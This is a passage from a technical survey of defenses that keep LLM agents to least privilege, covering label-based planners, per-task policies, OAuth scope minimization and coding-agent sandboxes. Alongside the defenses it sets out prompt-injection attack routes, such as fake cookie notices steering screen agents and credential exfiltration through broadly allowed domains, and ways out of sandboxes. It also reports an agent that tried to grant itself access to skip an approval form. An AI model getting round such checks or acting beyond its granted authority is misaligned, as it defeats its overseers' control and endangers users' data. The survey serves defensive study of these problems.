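| FIDES with restricted answers | Yes | Yes | If the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer | Only if the planner can list the possible actions |

A plan-then-execute agent with a quarantined model can also do the first two tasks. If its plan is a program with branches, it can handle the meeting by checking for a request and creating the event only if it finds one. For the to-do list, it would need a branch for every job that might be on the list.

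Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 user tasks this way. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model, and 20 that are data-dependent. Only 5% of the workspace tasks are data-dependent, compared with more than 40% in both banking and Slack.

### What FIDES lost on AgentDojo

The scores below are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, with no attack under way:

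| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, with policies | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with policies | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1, than a basic planner under the same policies. Those policies had already cut the basic planner's score by about half. For a company choosing between FIDES and an undefended agent, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows, where FIDES scores 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 lower with o1.

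They also report that FIDES's extra machinery reduces utility by only 6.3% with o1 when the policy checks are off. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points, partly because it confused variable names and did not consistently use the quarantined model when needed.

With o1, most of the remaining loss came from the policies, and many of the refusals were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy on consequential actions forbids. Under the policies, FIDES with o1 completed 56.2% of banking tasks, the same percentage as are data-independent. It completed 54.3% of tasks in Slack, where 57.1% of tasks are data-independent.

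The match isn't exact task by task, because an agent sometimes passed a data-dependent task by a lucky guess or by correctly doing nothing. But it suggests that a better planner would have completed few additional tasks in those two settings without a looser policy. In workspace and travel, where at least 90% of tasks are data-independent, FIDES with o1 completed only 64.5% and 68%, so better planning could still help.

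### Labels in a web browser

GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and most AgentDojo tasks need only a few calls. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested labels with current models in a web browser. A browser is harder to protect because a click may follow a link or delete an account, and one page may contain a shop's text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number.

SPIDES relies on website operators to label the parts of each page. It hides text that would restrict the agent's later actions, as FIDES does, but when an action would break a policy, it asks the user for approval. The agent completed 56 tasks on a set of 28 simulated websites at the following rates, which combine the separate results for data-independent and data-dependent tasks:

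| Model | Undefended | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% |

With SPIDES, three models lost between 5 and 11 points, much less than FIDES lost on AgentDojo. Opus 5.5 gained nine points. In its undefended runs, safety filters blocked some tasks when it read files containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that text from the main model. The gain depends on the filters and the test material, so it doesn't show that hiding text helps an agent plan. SPIDES blocked every attack, even though the test let the attacker choose a model's output once that model had read untrusted text.

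SPIDES completed 92% to 98.7% of the 15 data-dependent tasks, depending on the model. It could do so because the agent can reveal hidden text and then ask permission for its next action. This reduces failures but requires more of the user's attention. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and although the simulated user approved every request, real users may tire of them. The researchers also ran all 15 tasks with a "negative fixture", which probably means that the condition in the request was not met, so the agent often had nothing to do.

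The same experiment tested UCM, a rival defense whose quarantined model can return values such as a number or a choice from a list to the planner, but no free text. UCM completed only 34% to 57% of the data-independent tasks and called the quarantined model 8 to 34 times per task, compared with one to three times for SPIDES. In six scenarios where the attacker planted misleading facts instead of instructions, UCM still allowed 43% to 63% of the attacks, because false data got through the restricted answers.

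### Agents that operate a computer screen

SPIDES works with the text and structure of web pages. Other agents look at screenshots and click on positions on the screen, so each step normally depends on what the screen last showed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to plan such work in advance by adapting CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design in which a model writes a complete program before it reads anything untrusted.

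The program calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen or find a button. Another quarantined model compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as a cookie notice, and returns yes or no. The program then follows the branch written for that result. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear. An average AgentDojo plan had about 52 lines of code, 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while a plan for operating a screen had about 213 lines, 41 calls and 40 branches. Any one run uses about half of a screen plan.

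Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without protection. The protected agent completed 62 of those tasks (57%) when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) when it had one.

The five-attempt figure assumes that something can identify the successful attempt. On a real computer, a failed attempt might also have deleted a file or sent a message before the next one began. But the comparison is unfair to the protected agent in one respect, because the researchers chose tasks that undefended Claude had already solved and might sometimes have failed on a second try.

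They also report a 19% improvement for small open models, from 24.4% for UI-TARS alone to 29.0% for a protected agent using UI-TARS. But the protected agent had three attempts and UI-TARS alone had one. With one attempt each, and excluding 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes, the protected agent completed 51 of 339 tasks and UI-TARS alone completed 60.

Even these results took considerable engineering. With general instructions, the protected UI-TARS agent completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It completed 35 after the researchers wrote detailed guidance on cookie notices, failed clicks and other common situations, and added the step that checks predictions against the screen. The researchers considered the effort comparable to building earlier frameworks for undefended screen agents.

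One task shows why planning without seeing the screen is hard. The user asks to browse the natural products database, and the browser is already open at drugs.com. Planners tended to leave the site and search the web for another database from their training data. The right page was several clicks away, under a list of drug categories, and no link in the site's search results had "natural products" in its title. A person could find the page by exploring the site, but the planner had to write every step of that exploration into the program beforehand.

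This design also has a security weakness specific to screens. A plan for browsing the web will usually include clicking on a cookie notice, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement and send the agent to a malicious site. The agent follows its plan but takes the branch the attacker wanted. CaMeL's label policies could limit such attacks if each tool had a definite effect, but a click's effect depends on the screen, and Foerster and colleagues left the policies out. They tried checking the vision model's answers with other models and with the page's underlying structure, and found attacks that got past both checks.

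### Tokens, delay and labor

Language-model services usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so extra model calls take more time and cost more money. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. They also built a version of FIDES for screens, which completed a similar number of tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version called the planner at every step and sent it the whole history each time, whereas CaMeL called the planner once.

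That multiple doesn't apply to every label-based agent. Zverev and colleagues estimate that SPIDES cost between $0.37 and $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent. Their estimate excludes providers' discounts for repeated input, so actual bills could be lower.

The delay can be more noticeable than the price. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested a defense based on information-flow analysis, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on sequences of several tasks. The defense raised the average running time from under 7 minutes to more than 26 and nearly tripled the number of tokens.

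A token check adds almost no time because it needs no language model. Every enforcement step that Suresh and Gao timed in AgentCap took less than 0.2 milliseconds, including 0.15 milliseconds to verify a three-level chain of delegation. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses language models to judge where an agent's action came from. Even with a small, fast model, this took an average of 2.9 seconds per case, about 20,000 times as long as issuing and verifying an AgentCap token.

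| Design | Measured by | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token for each call | Suresh and Gao | Under 0.2 milliseconds per enforcement step |
| Model that checks an action's origin | *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* | 2.9 seconds per case with a small model |
| Labels in a browser | Zverev and colleagues | Roughly double the price |
| Information-flow analysis on longer work | *PrivacyFlow* | 2.9 times the tokens, 3.9 times the running time |
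| Whole plan written in advance, for screens | Foerster and colleagues | 1.88 times the tokens |
| Planner called at each step, for screens | Foerster and colleagues | 29.6 times the tokens |

These systems did different tasks and offer different protection, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. Using fewer tokens doesn't always reduce delay. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that its isolated planner used less than half as many tokens as Progent, a policy-based defense, but took longer to run.

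Ordinary engineering could reduce some of the overhead. FIDES makes one tool call at a time and sends the quarantined model one question at a time, and Costa and colleagues say that it could combine questions and run calls in parallel. The labor is harder to estimate. AgentCap's fast check requires a developer to write a policy for each application, and SPIDES requires website operators to label their pages and update the labels as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this labeling to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, but they did not measure the work involved.

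### Will better models close the gap?

Foerster and colleagues expect the loss of utility to shrink as models plan better, without any change to the security design. The choice of planner mattered more in their tests than the choice of model that reads the screen, which changed the share of tasks completed within five attempts by at most 3.3 points. GPT-5 did best of nine planners, solving 12 of 17 tasks, and weaker planners often left out the branches needed to recover when something unexpected happened. FIDES's results also support this, since replacing GPT-4o with o1 reduced the loss caused by its machinery from 23.7 points to 6.3. Foerster and colleagues also argue that many tasks only seem to depend on live data, because a planner that knows how applications usually behave can predict most of what will appear.

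But they name data dependence as the main limitation of their approach. A vague request with no description of the computer's starting state makes the number of branches grow exponentially. They acknowledge that both CaMeL and FIDES work poorly when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take, as a to-do list does.

A better planner can find a workable plan when one exists and write more of the branches a task might need, but it cannot choose the right calls for a to-do list it hasn't read. For such data-dependent tasks, either the user has to approve the actions or the policy has to let the data influence them. About a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, as are about a quarter of those used to test SPIDES. The benchmarks' designers chose the mix of tasks, so these experiments don't show how common such tasks are in real work. An assistant whose user mostly says "deal with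 my inbox" would face a much larger share.

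## Who writes the permissions, and can they be kept narrow?

A user who tells an agent to "sort out my travel" hasn't said whether it may book a flight, how much it may spend or whether it may cancel a hotel. A Biometric Update column makes the same point about a request for dashboard access, which describes the desired result but not a permission. Someone or something has to specify the permissions before a monitor can enforce them.

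Surapani and colleagues list several levels at which the gap exists: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the values in the call, how much of the result the model gets back, and what a helper agent may do. An agent that rightly has a booking tool can still book the wrong flight or see a passport number it doesn't need.

### Policies written by hand

Operators can write rules before any user makes a request, as they do for AgentCap and ScopeGate, but those rules have to cover every request the agent might get. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that sending email is legitimate when the user wants to send Alice an update, but dangerous when the user only wants a summary of unread mail. A policy that serves both requests has to allow sending, and an injection in the unread mail can exploit that permission.

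Hand-written rules work well when the people writing them know something the agent can't find out. Shi and colleagues tested this on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated attacks. Rules written by a model reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and rules with added human knowledge reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that got past the model's rules used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools, so a person would also have needed to know which tools to trust.

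Software enforces a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone, even with tools that check the rules for type errors and overlapping conditions. Developers also include more privileges than a task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and found 6,590 of them over-privileged.

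### A model that writes a policy for each task

Progent has a language model write a policy for each request. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week":

1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
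2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account and post on Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect immediately.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes adding the tool for sending email, that change also needs approval.

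The model doesn't decide whether a change is wider or narrower. Progent leaves that to an SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The solver's check covers every possible argument value, so persuasive text can't cause a wider policy to be accepted as a narrower one. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

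With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement could not have stopped any attack. The low rate came from the policies GPT-4o wrote, including those it revised after reading attackers' text. Attacks that told GPT-4o to allow more tools raised the rate only slightly.

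Policies written by a model can also be too narrow. Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, and it completed 66 of the 97 tasks (68.04%), compared with 76 (78.35%) for AgentCap. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64% and AgentCap 74.88%. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so legitimate calls with other values failed.

This comparison favors AgentCap because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand from the benchmark's list of tasks, while Progent's model wrote a policy for each task at runtime. Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved utility in their own tests. They also gave Progent a fixed rule that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, so the model's policies mainly limited what the agent could change or send.

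### Can a model set its own limits?

Mellafe Zuvic bans models from influencing ScopeGate's approved lists, arguing that this would be circular because an injection that can corrupt a model's tool call can also corrupt its judgment of which calls to allow. The ban even covers rules that a model drafts offline before deployment.

A model can avoid this problem by writing the policy before it reads any untrusted text. Progent writes its first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Bouras and colleagues' CapScope also sets its limit before the agent reads any file. When Shi and colleagues kept Progent's first policy unchanged throughout each AgentDojo task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time.

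This protects the first policy from injections in tool results, but attack text can also arrive in the request. Shi and colleagues assume the request is harmless, but *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does not, because users may paste in text from a web page. Mellafe Zuvic's threat model also includes a model that someone tampered with before deployment, which might write a bad policy even if it had read no attack text.

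Many tasks, such as Alice's to-do list, also can't be finished under the first policy, so the policy has to be updated. Each update brings back the circularity because the model has now read text that a stranger may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its limits. The solver keeps Progent from doing this silently, but someone still has to judge the request for wider access.

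Operators can add an outer limit that the model can't change. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining a ceiling for each role, a classifier that judges the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent lets an organization write fixed rules that take priority over the model's. When no fixed rule covers a call, the model's policy decides, so the organization has to explicitly forbid whatever it wants to rule out. Shi and colleagues claim that Progent confines an agent to the calls the fixed rules allow, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

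### Permissions derived from a service's own scopes

MiniScope uses ordinary code to work out which permissions a plan needs. The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope looks up which of the service's OAuth scopes permit each one, using the service's public documentation. It then chooses scopes to minimize

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

where *x*(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *s* and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a scope is the number of different operations it permits. The chosen scopes must cover every call in the plan.

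This takes some calculation because several scopes may permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. Scope names can also mislead. Outlook's `Mail.Read` is documented as permitting some operations that `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't, even though its name suggests a narrower scope.

Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same job. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The three proprietary models usually chose enough access to complete the plan, but often chose too much. Newer models may do better, but MiniScope's solver already chooses permissions without a model and adds only 1% to 6% to an agent's running time.

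Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. In 2025, six of them requested permission for more operations than their supported actions needed:

| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
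| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail.

The permissions MiniScope selects are minimal only in the number of operations they allow. That count ignores how harmful each operation is and whose data it reaches. For example, Google has one scope for reading public calendar events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both permit the same operations, so MiniScope puts them at the same level.

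There may also be no single narrowest choice. Suppose two scopes both permit the call an agent needs, but one also exposes the user's contacts and the other exposes account settings. Neither scope contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this situation in real lists of scopes. MiniScope would choose the scope with fewer operations, although the user might prefer the other.

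A more serious limit is that MiniScope finds the least privilege for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterward. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user for full access to Gmail, and the user has to notice that a reply doesn't require this. If an injected instruction needs only permissions the agent already has, such as an instruction to send the reply to someone else, MiniScope doesn't prompt the user.

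### Revealing a tool only when the next step needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, a method for controlling which tools an agent can see at each step. Each tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The software finds a sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the agent only what the next step requires. A risky tool stays hidden until the software has recorded a particular authorization.

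For example, an agent replying to Dana's email about a budget can't see the sending tool until the software records `recipient_confirmed`. An agent asked only to summarize the email never sees it. When several sequences would work, the software chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. A larger λ makes the software accept a longer route to avoid a risky tool.

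Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful too early, with three injections for each task. When the software chose tools without considering risk, 25% of attacks led to the risky call. With gating, none did. The results were the same for all seven models. The 25% depends on the test's design, because the researchers built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. When they let injected text forge the authorization, the rate with gating rose to 25%.

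The gate can also be too strict. With λ at 0.5, half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because the agent never saw it. With λ at 2, none failed for that reason.

The authorizations are weak. In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email records `recipient_confirmed` and `deletion_approved`. Iyer and Suresh Babu say these facts come from verified metadata or the user's explicit action, but metadata can't show that a user wants an email deleted. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't check a tool's arguments once the agent can see the tool, so an injection could still change the recipient of the reply to Dana.

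### What a user's approval covers

Progent and MiniScope both ask the user when an agent needs more authority. The user's approval is clear only if they can see what it permits. In Biometric Update's account, the software finds the dashboard that a user, Emily, wants in a catalog of those she may discover, and asks her to choose if two match. It then shows her exactly what the agent will submit. Her approval covers one request for viewing access to that dashboard and expires if the agent doesn't use it. Her choice both identifies the object and permits the action, as it would in a file dialog that returns an open file.

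The agent must also be unable to press the button for her. For risky requests, the column recommends proof that an agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or other biometric check. An agent may try to bypass approval even without an attacker. In one of the author's tests, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself after a tester mentioned a deadline.

More precise approvals require asking the user more often. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude showed users the function and arguments for every call to a custom MCP server, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about risky actions, and the ChatGPT and Claude connectors asked once at setup. MiniScope uses phone-style permission options: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or don't allow. Choosing "always allow" reduces interruptions but leaves the permission in place after the task ends. Every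 later call may then be properly authorized even though the agent holds more authority than it needs, a distinction *CreepScope* (2026) also draws.

To estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt users, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. The confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits. When a language model played the user, MiniScope required confirmation a quarter as often as a system with separate permissions for each operation. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't measure approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading and click yes.

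Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. A task can involve several updates, so we can't infer from this how many tasks would be interrupted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious user who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any malicious address. The result shows how well careful review can work, but someone who has already answered many requests that day may be less careful.

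### Finding policy errors before deployment

A policy can allow too much in one place and too little in another. Suresh and Gao built an analyzer that looks for both kinds of error in AgentCap policies before an agent runs. It checks which permissions an agent can hold at the same time, and whether the agent can get all the permissions it needs for each job the developer listed.

The analyzer checked all 28 pairs of the eight permissions in the customer-service policy. It found no way for an agent to have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. But it also found the conflict described earlier, which kept every agent from using `delete_customer`. The banking policy had a similar fault. After Suresh and Gao corrected it, the analyzer confirmed that all six listed jobs were possible.

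The analyzer can't find a job the developer forgot to list, and it didn't flag the unprotected arguments and unlabeled fields that let attacks through with GPT-4o. Suresh and Gao say they could extend it to flag these. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

People are more likely to notice permissions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. An employee whose agent can't delete a customer's record will probably complain, and the quickest fix is to widen the rule. An agent with too much authority completes its tasks as usual, so the error can go unnoticed until the agent misuses that authority.

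## How is least privilege enforced in agents now in use?

A user who never writes a policy gets the product developer's default permissions. For a coding agent, those defaults apply to a computer that usually holds the user's private files and login keys. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) can each run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses those commands can reach.

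### What coding agents can reach by default

The operating system enforces these limits while a command runs. On macOS, all three products use Seatbelt, which applies a set of rules to a command and every program it starts. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Cursor mainly uses Landlock, which restricts access to files, and seccomp, which blocks unsafe requests to the operating system. This is stronger than checking a command's text, because the sandbox also limits any code the command runs. For example, `npm test` looks harmless but runs whatever code the project's tests contain.

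The table gives the defaults for commands run on the user's own computer, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | Used where possible in the recommended mode |
| Files a sandboxed command can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
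| Files it can read | Most of the computer | Files outside the project too, unless a rule forbids it | Files outside the project too |
| Network | No addresses allowed at first | Off | A built-in list of common developer sites |

Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all restrict writing much more than reading. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's default lets commands read files containing credentials, and the tool has no built-in list of such files to hide. Under Cursor's default, sandboxed commands can always read the folder that holds a user's login keys for remote servers, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. In October 2026, Cursor added a stricter option that limits reading to the project and a few necessary system files. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to restrict reading similarly in Codex, by denying access to the whole disk and then reopening the folders that common tools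 need.

Network limits matter more when reading is unrestricted, because a key that a command can read does little harm if the command can't send it anywhere. Cursor's built-in list of allowed sites includes github.com and every address under googleapis.com, where anyone can rent storage from Google. In theory, an injected instruction could make a sandboxed command read a login key and upload it to the attacker's storage there. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com can let data out. Codex avoids this by keeping the network off, but it must then ask for permission whenever a command needs to download something.

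GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on a separate machine instead of the user's computer. GitHub says the default firewall lets the agent reach GitHub and a list of sites for downloading software, but that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

### Files that give a program more authority

Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority also applies to sandboxes. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, runs small scripts called hooks at certain points, such as before saving a change. Hooks normally run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so a sandboxed command with permission to write one would gain authority over everything the user can access.

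All three products protect a project's hooks, even though they are inside a folder the agent may otherwise change. Zed, another code editor, doesn't even let its agent request permission to write to the folder that contains the hooks.

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) includes part of the Seatbelt rules that Cursor generates. They block writes to files whose names match certain patterns, with exceptions such as five subfolders of Cursor's settings folder. Like the list of forbidden names that Hardy rejected, these rules don't protect any file that nobody thought to include. OpenAI warns that a user or another tool may run a build script outside the sandbox after the agent has changed it. A coding agent often has to edit build scripts, so a list can't protect all of them without interfering with its work.

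### What the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that hides a file from commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. Copilot's firewall doesn't cover them either, and Codex leaves them to separate controls.

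A user can isolate more of the system by running all of Claude Code in a container, as Anthropic suggests. The container limits what the agent can do to the user's computer. But an agent that has a token for a remote mail server could still forward an invoice to a stranger, because the token determines what it can do on that server.

Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool whose server labels it destructive. This helps when the server is honest, but a malicious server can leave out the label.

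Some legitimate commands can't run inside a sandbox, so each product has a way to run commands outside it. When a command fails, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. In the ordinary manual mode, the user has to approve this unless a rule already allows the command. For example, a rule that allows every `curl` command also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

The operating system enforces the boundary, but a person or another model often decides when a command may cross it. Cursor's recommended mode gives this decision to a small language model, which the company says can make mistakes. Codex asks the user by default but can send requests to a reviewing agent instead. If that review fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the action.

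Haugland reports that Cursor's agents at first kept repeating commands the sandbox had blocked. The company changed the error messages to include the restriction and sometimes a recommendation to request more access. The agents then recovered better from blocked commands, but the change also makes requests for more access a routine part of their work.

Administrators can block some of these ways out of the sandbox. They can stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside it. They can also make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable, instead of running commands unsandboxed as it does by default. OpenAI requires its own employees' Codex agents to stay in the sandbox and to get approval before contacting unfamiliar addresses.

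### Using a credential without seeing it

An agent that pushes code or downloads a private package needs a credential. Claude Code has an optional feature called masking that lets a command use one without reading it. Suppose a user masks a GitHub token and allows it only at `api.github.com`:

1. The command receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the token.
2. It puts the placeholder in a request to GitHub.
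3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request.

If the command sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it, which addresses the weakness of credentials that work for anyone who copies them. But the command can still do anything at `api.github.com` that the token permits, so an injection can still delete a repository. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder, which requires an experimental setting.

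Other products keep credentials away from the agent in different ways. The cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while it installs a project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. In Docker's sandbox for Cursor, a proxy on the host computer intercepts the login so that the resulting credentials never enter the sandbox.

### Capsicum

Capsicum is an example of a capability-based sandbox. Its developers presented it in 2010, and it has been part of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, since version 9.0. A program starts normally and opens the files and network connections it needs. It then enters capability mode and loses all the permissions that came from its user's account, keeping only the file descriptors it already holds.

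Each descriptor can carry its own limits, such as permission to read but not write. One program can later send another more descriptors through a local connection called a Unix socket, which follows the object-capability rule of introduction.

In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, `cat` needs only two descriptors but normally runs with all of the user's authority. In Capsicum's capability mode, it would have only those two descriptors. An attacker who took control of `cat` could then damage `bar.txt` but couldn't open the user's login keys using their path.

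Today's agent sandboxes resemble Capsicum in that a command loses much of its user's authority and can't regain it by itself. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox also removes the command's direct network access, leaving it only a connection to a proxy. Like one of Miller's intermediaries, the proxy passes on some requests and refuses others.

A sandbox limits a command's ambient authority to the project folder but doesn't remove it. The command still opens files by name, and the operating system checks each name against rules. If the user asks the agent to fix one file, a command run by mistake can delete all the others, because it has access to the whole folder instead of a descriptor for the one file it needs.

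Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to granting access for a single command. The model lists the extra network addresses a command needs. A classifier, a second model that judges whether actions are safe, then reviews the command and the list. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those addresses, and only while it runs. However, the model still requests access by writing names, much as it does in AgentCap.

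A coding agent has to run compilers, test suites and other existing programs, most of which expect to open files by name. Developers would have to adapt many of them, or the software that launches them, to work with descriptors alone. CloudABI, an earlier programming interface based on Capsicum, supported portable programs that relied only on capabilities, but its developers abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest and recommended the WebAssembly System Interface instead.

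Using Capsicum for agents would also require someone to choose the descriptors before each command. If the model chose them after reading a stranger's text, the stranger could influence the choice.

### Gateways that deny by default

A sandbox can't enforce rules about refunds or changes to a customer's account, because those happen on another company's server. Businesses can instead put a gateway between the agent and its tools and have it block every call unless a rule allows it.

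In guidance published in September 2026, the cloud company AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, call this the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They name two ways to do it at scale: Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine.

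Suppose a shop's support agent proposes a refund of $400. The gateway holds the call and sends the policy engine the agent's identity, the tool's name, the order and the amount. If the only refund rule allows up to $100, no rule permits this call, so the gateway refuses it. The gateway adds the check on arguments that common agent frameworks lack by default. Like ScopeGate, it would still allow an injected request that stayed within the limit.

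The guidance also advises companies to filter data before the model sees it. If an employee can't open a record in the company's ordinary software, an agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to retrieve it. This would prevent the salary leak described earlier, but it wouldn't stop an agent from forwarding a user's own invoice to a stranger.

To reduce that danger, the guidance recommends that no single component combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The workflow in the GitLost demonstration had all three. An email assistant needs all three too, so a company following this advice has to divide the assistant into parts, as dual-model designs do.

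The guidance recommends that companies automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm, and then revoke its credentials, block its outgoing traffic and disable its tools. Detecting unusual behavior requires at least 30 days of data on what the agent normally does. Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents keep running during that month, with the gateway's rules already in force.

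AWS sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the main recommendation doesn't depend on its products. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a similar rule for coding agents' network access. The proxy blocks an agent's calls unless the policy lists both the address and the program contacting it. The default policy fully supports Claude Code, but Codex can't make its calls until the user writes a policy for it.

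OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications. The ranking supports the guidance's warning against relying on written instructions to the model, but doesn't show which control works best.

### Labels in shipped products

At least one product, Microsoft's Agent Framework, supports information-flow labels through FIDES. FIDES protects people only if developers build applications with it and label their data correctly.

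The sandbox and approval settings described above for coding agents check paths, addresses and commands, but they don't record whether a stranger wrote the text that led to a command. They also don't give untrusted text to a quarantined model. Codex reduces its exposure by searching a stored index of the web by default instead of opening live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because the index can also contain an attacker's page.

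### How many agents use these controls?

Companies publish little about how widely people use these controls. Haugland wrote in February 2026 that a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox. The share has probably risen since May, when Cursor changed its recommended default to a mode that uses the sandbox. Haugland also reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but he doesn't explain how the company compared them. Users who chose the sandbox may have given their agents different work.

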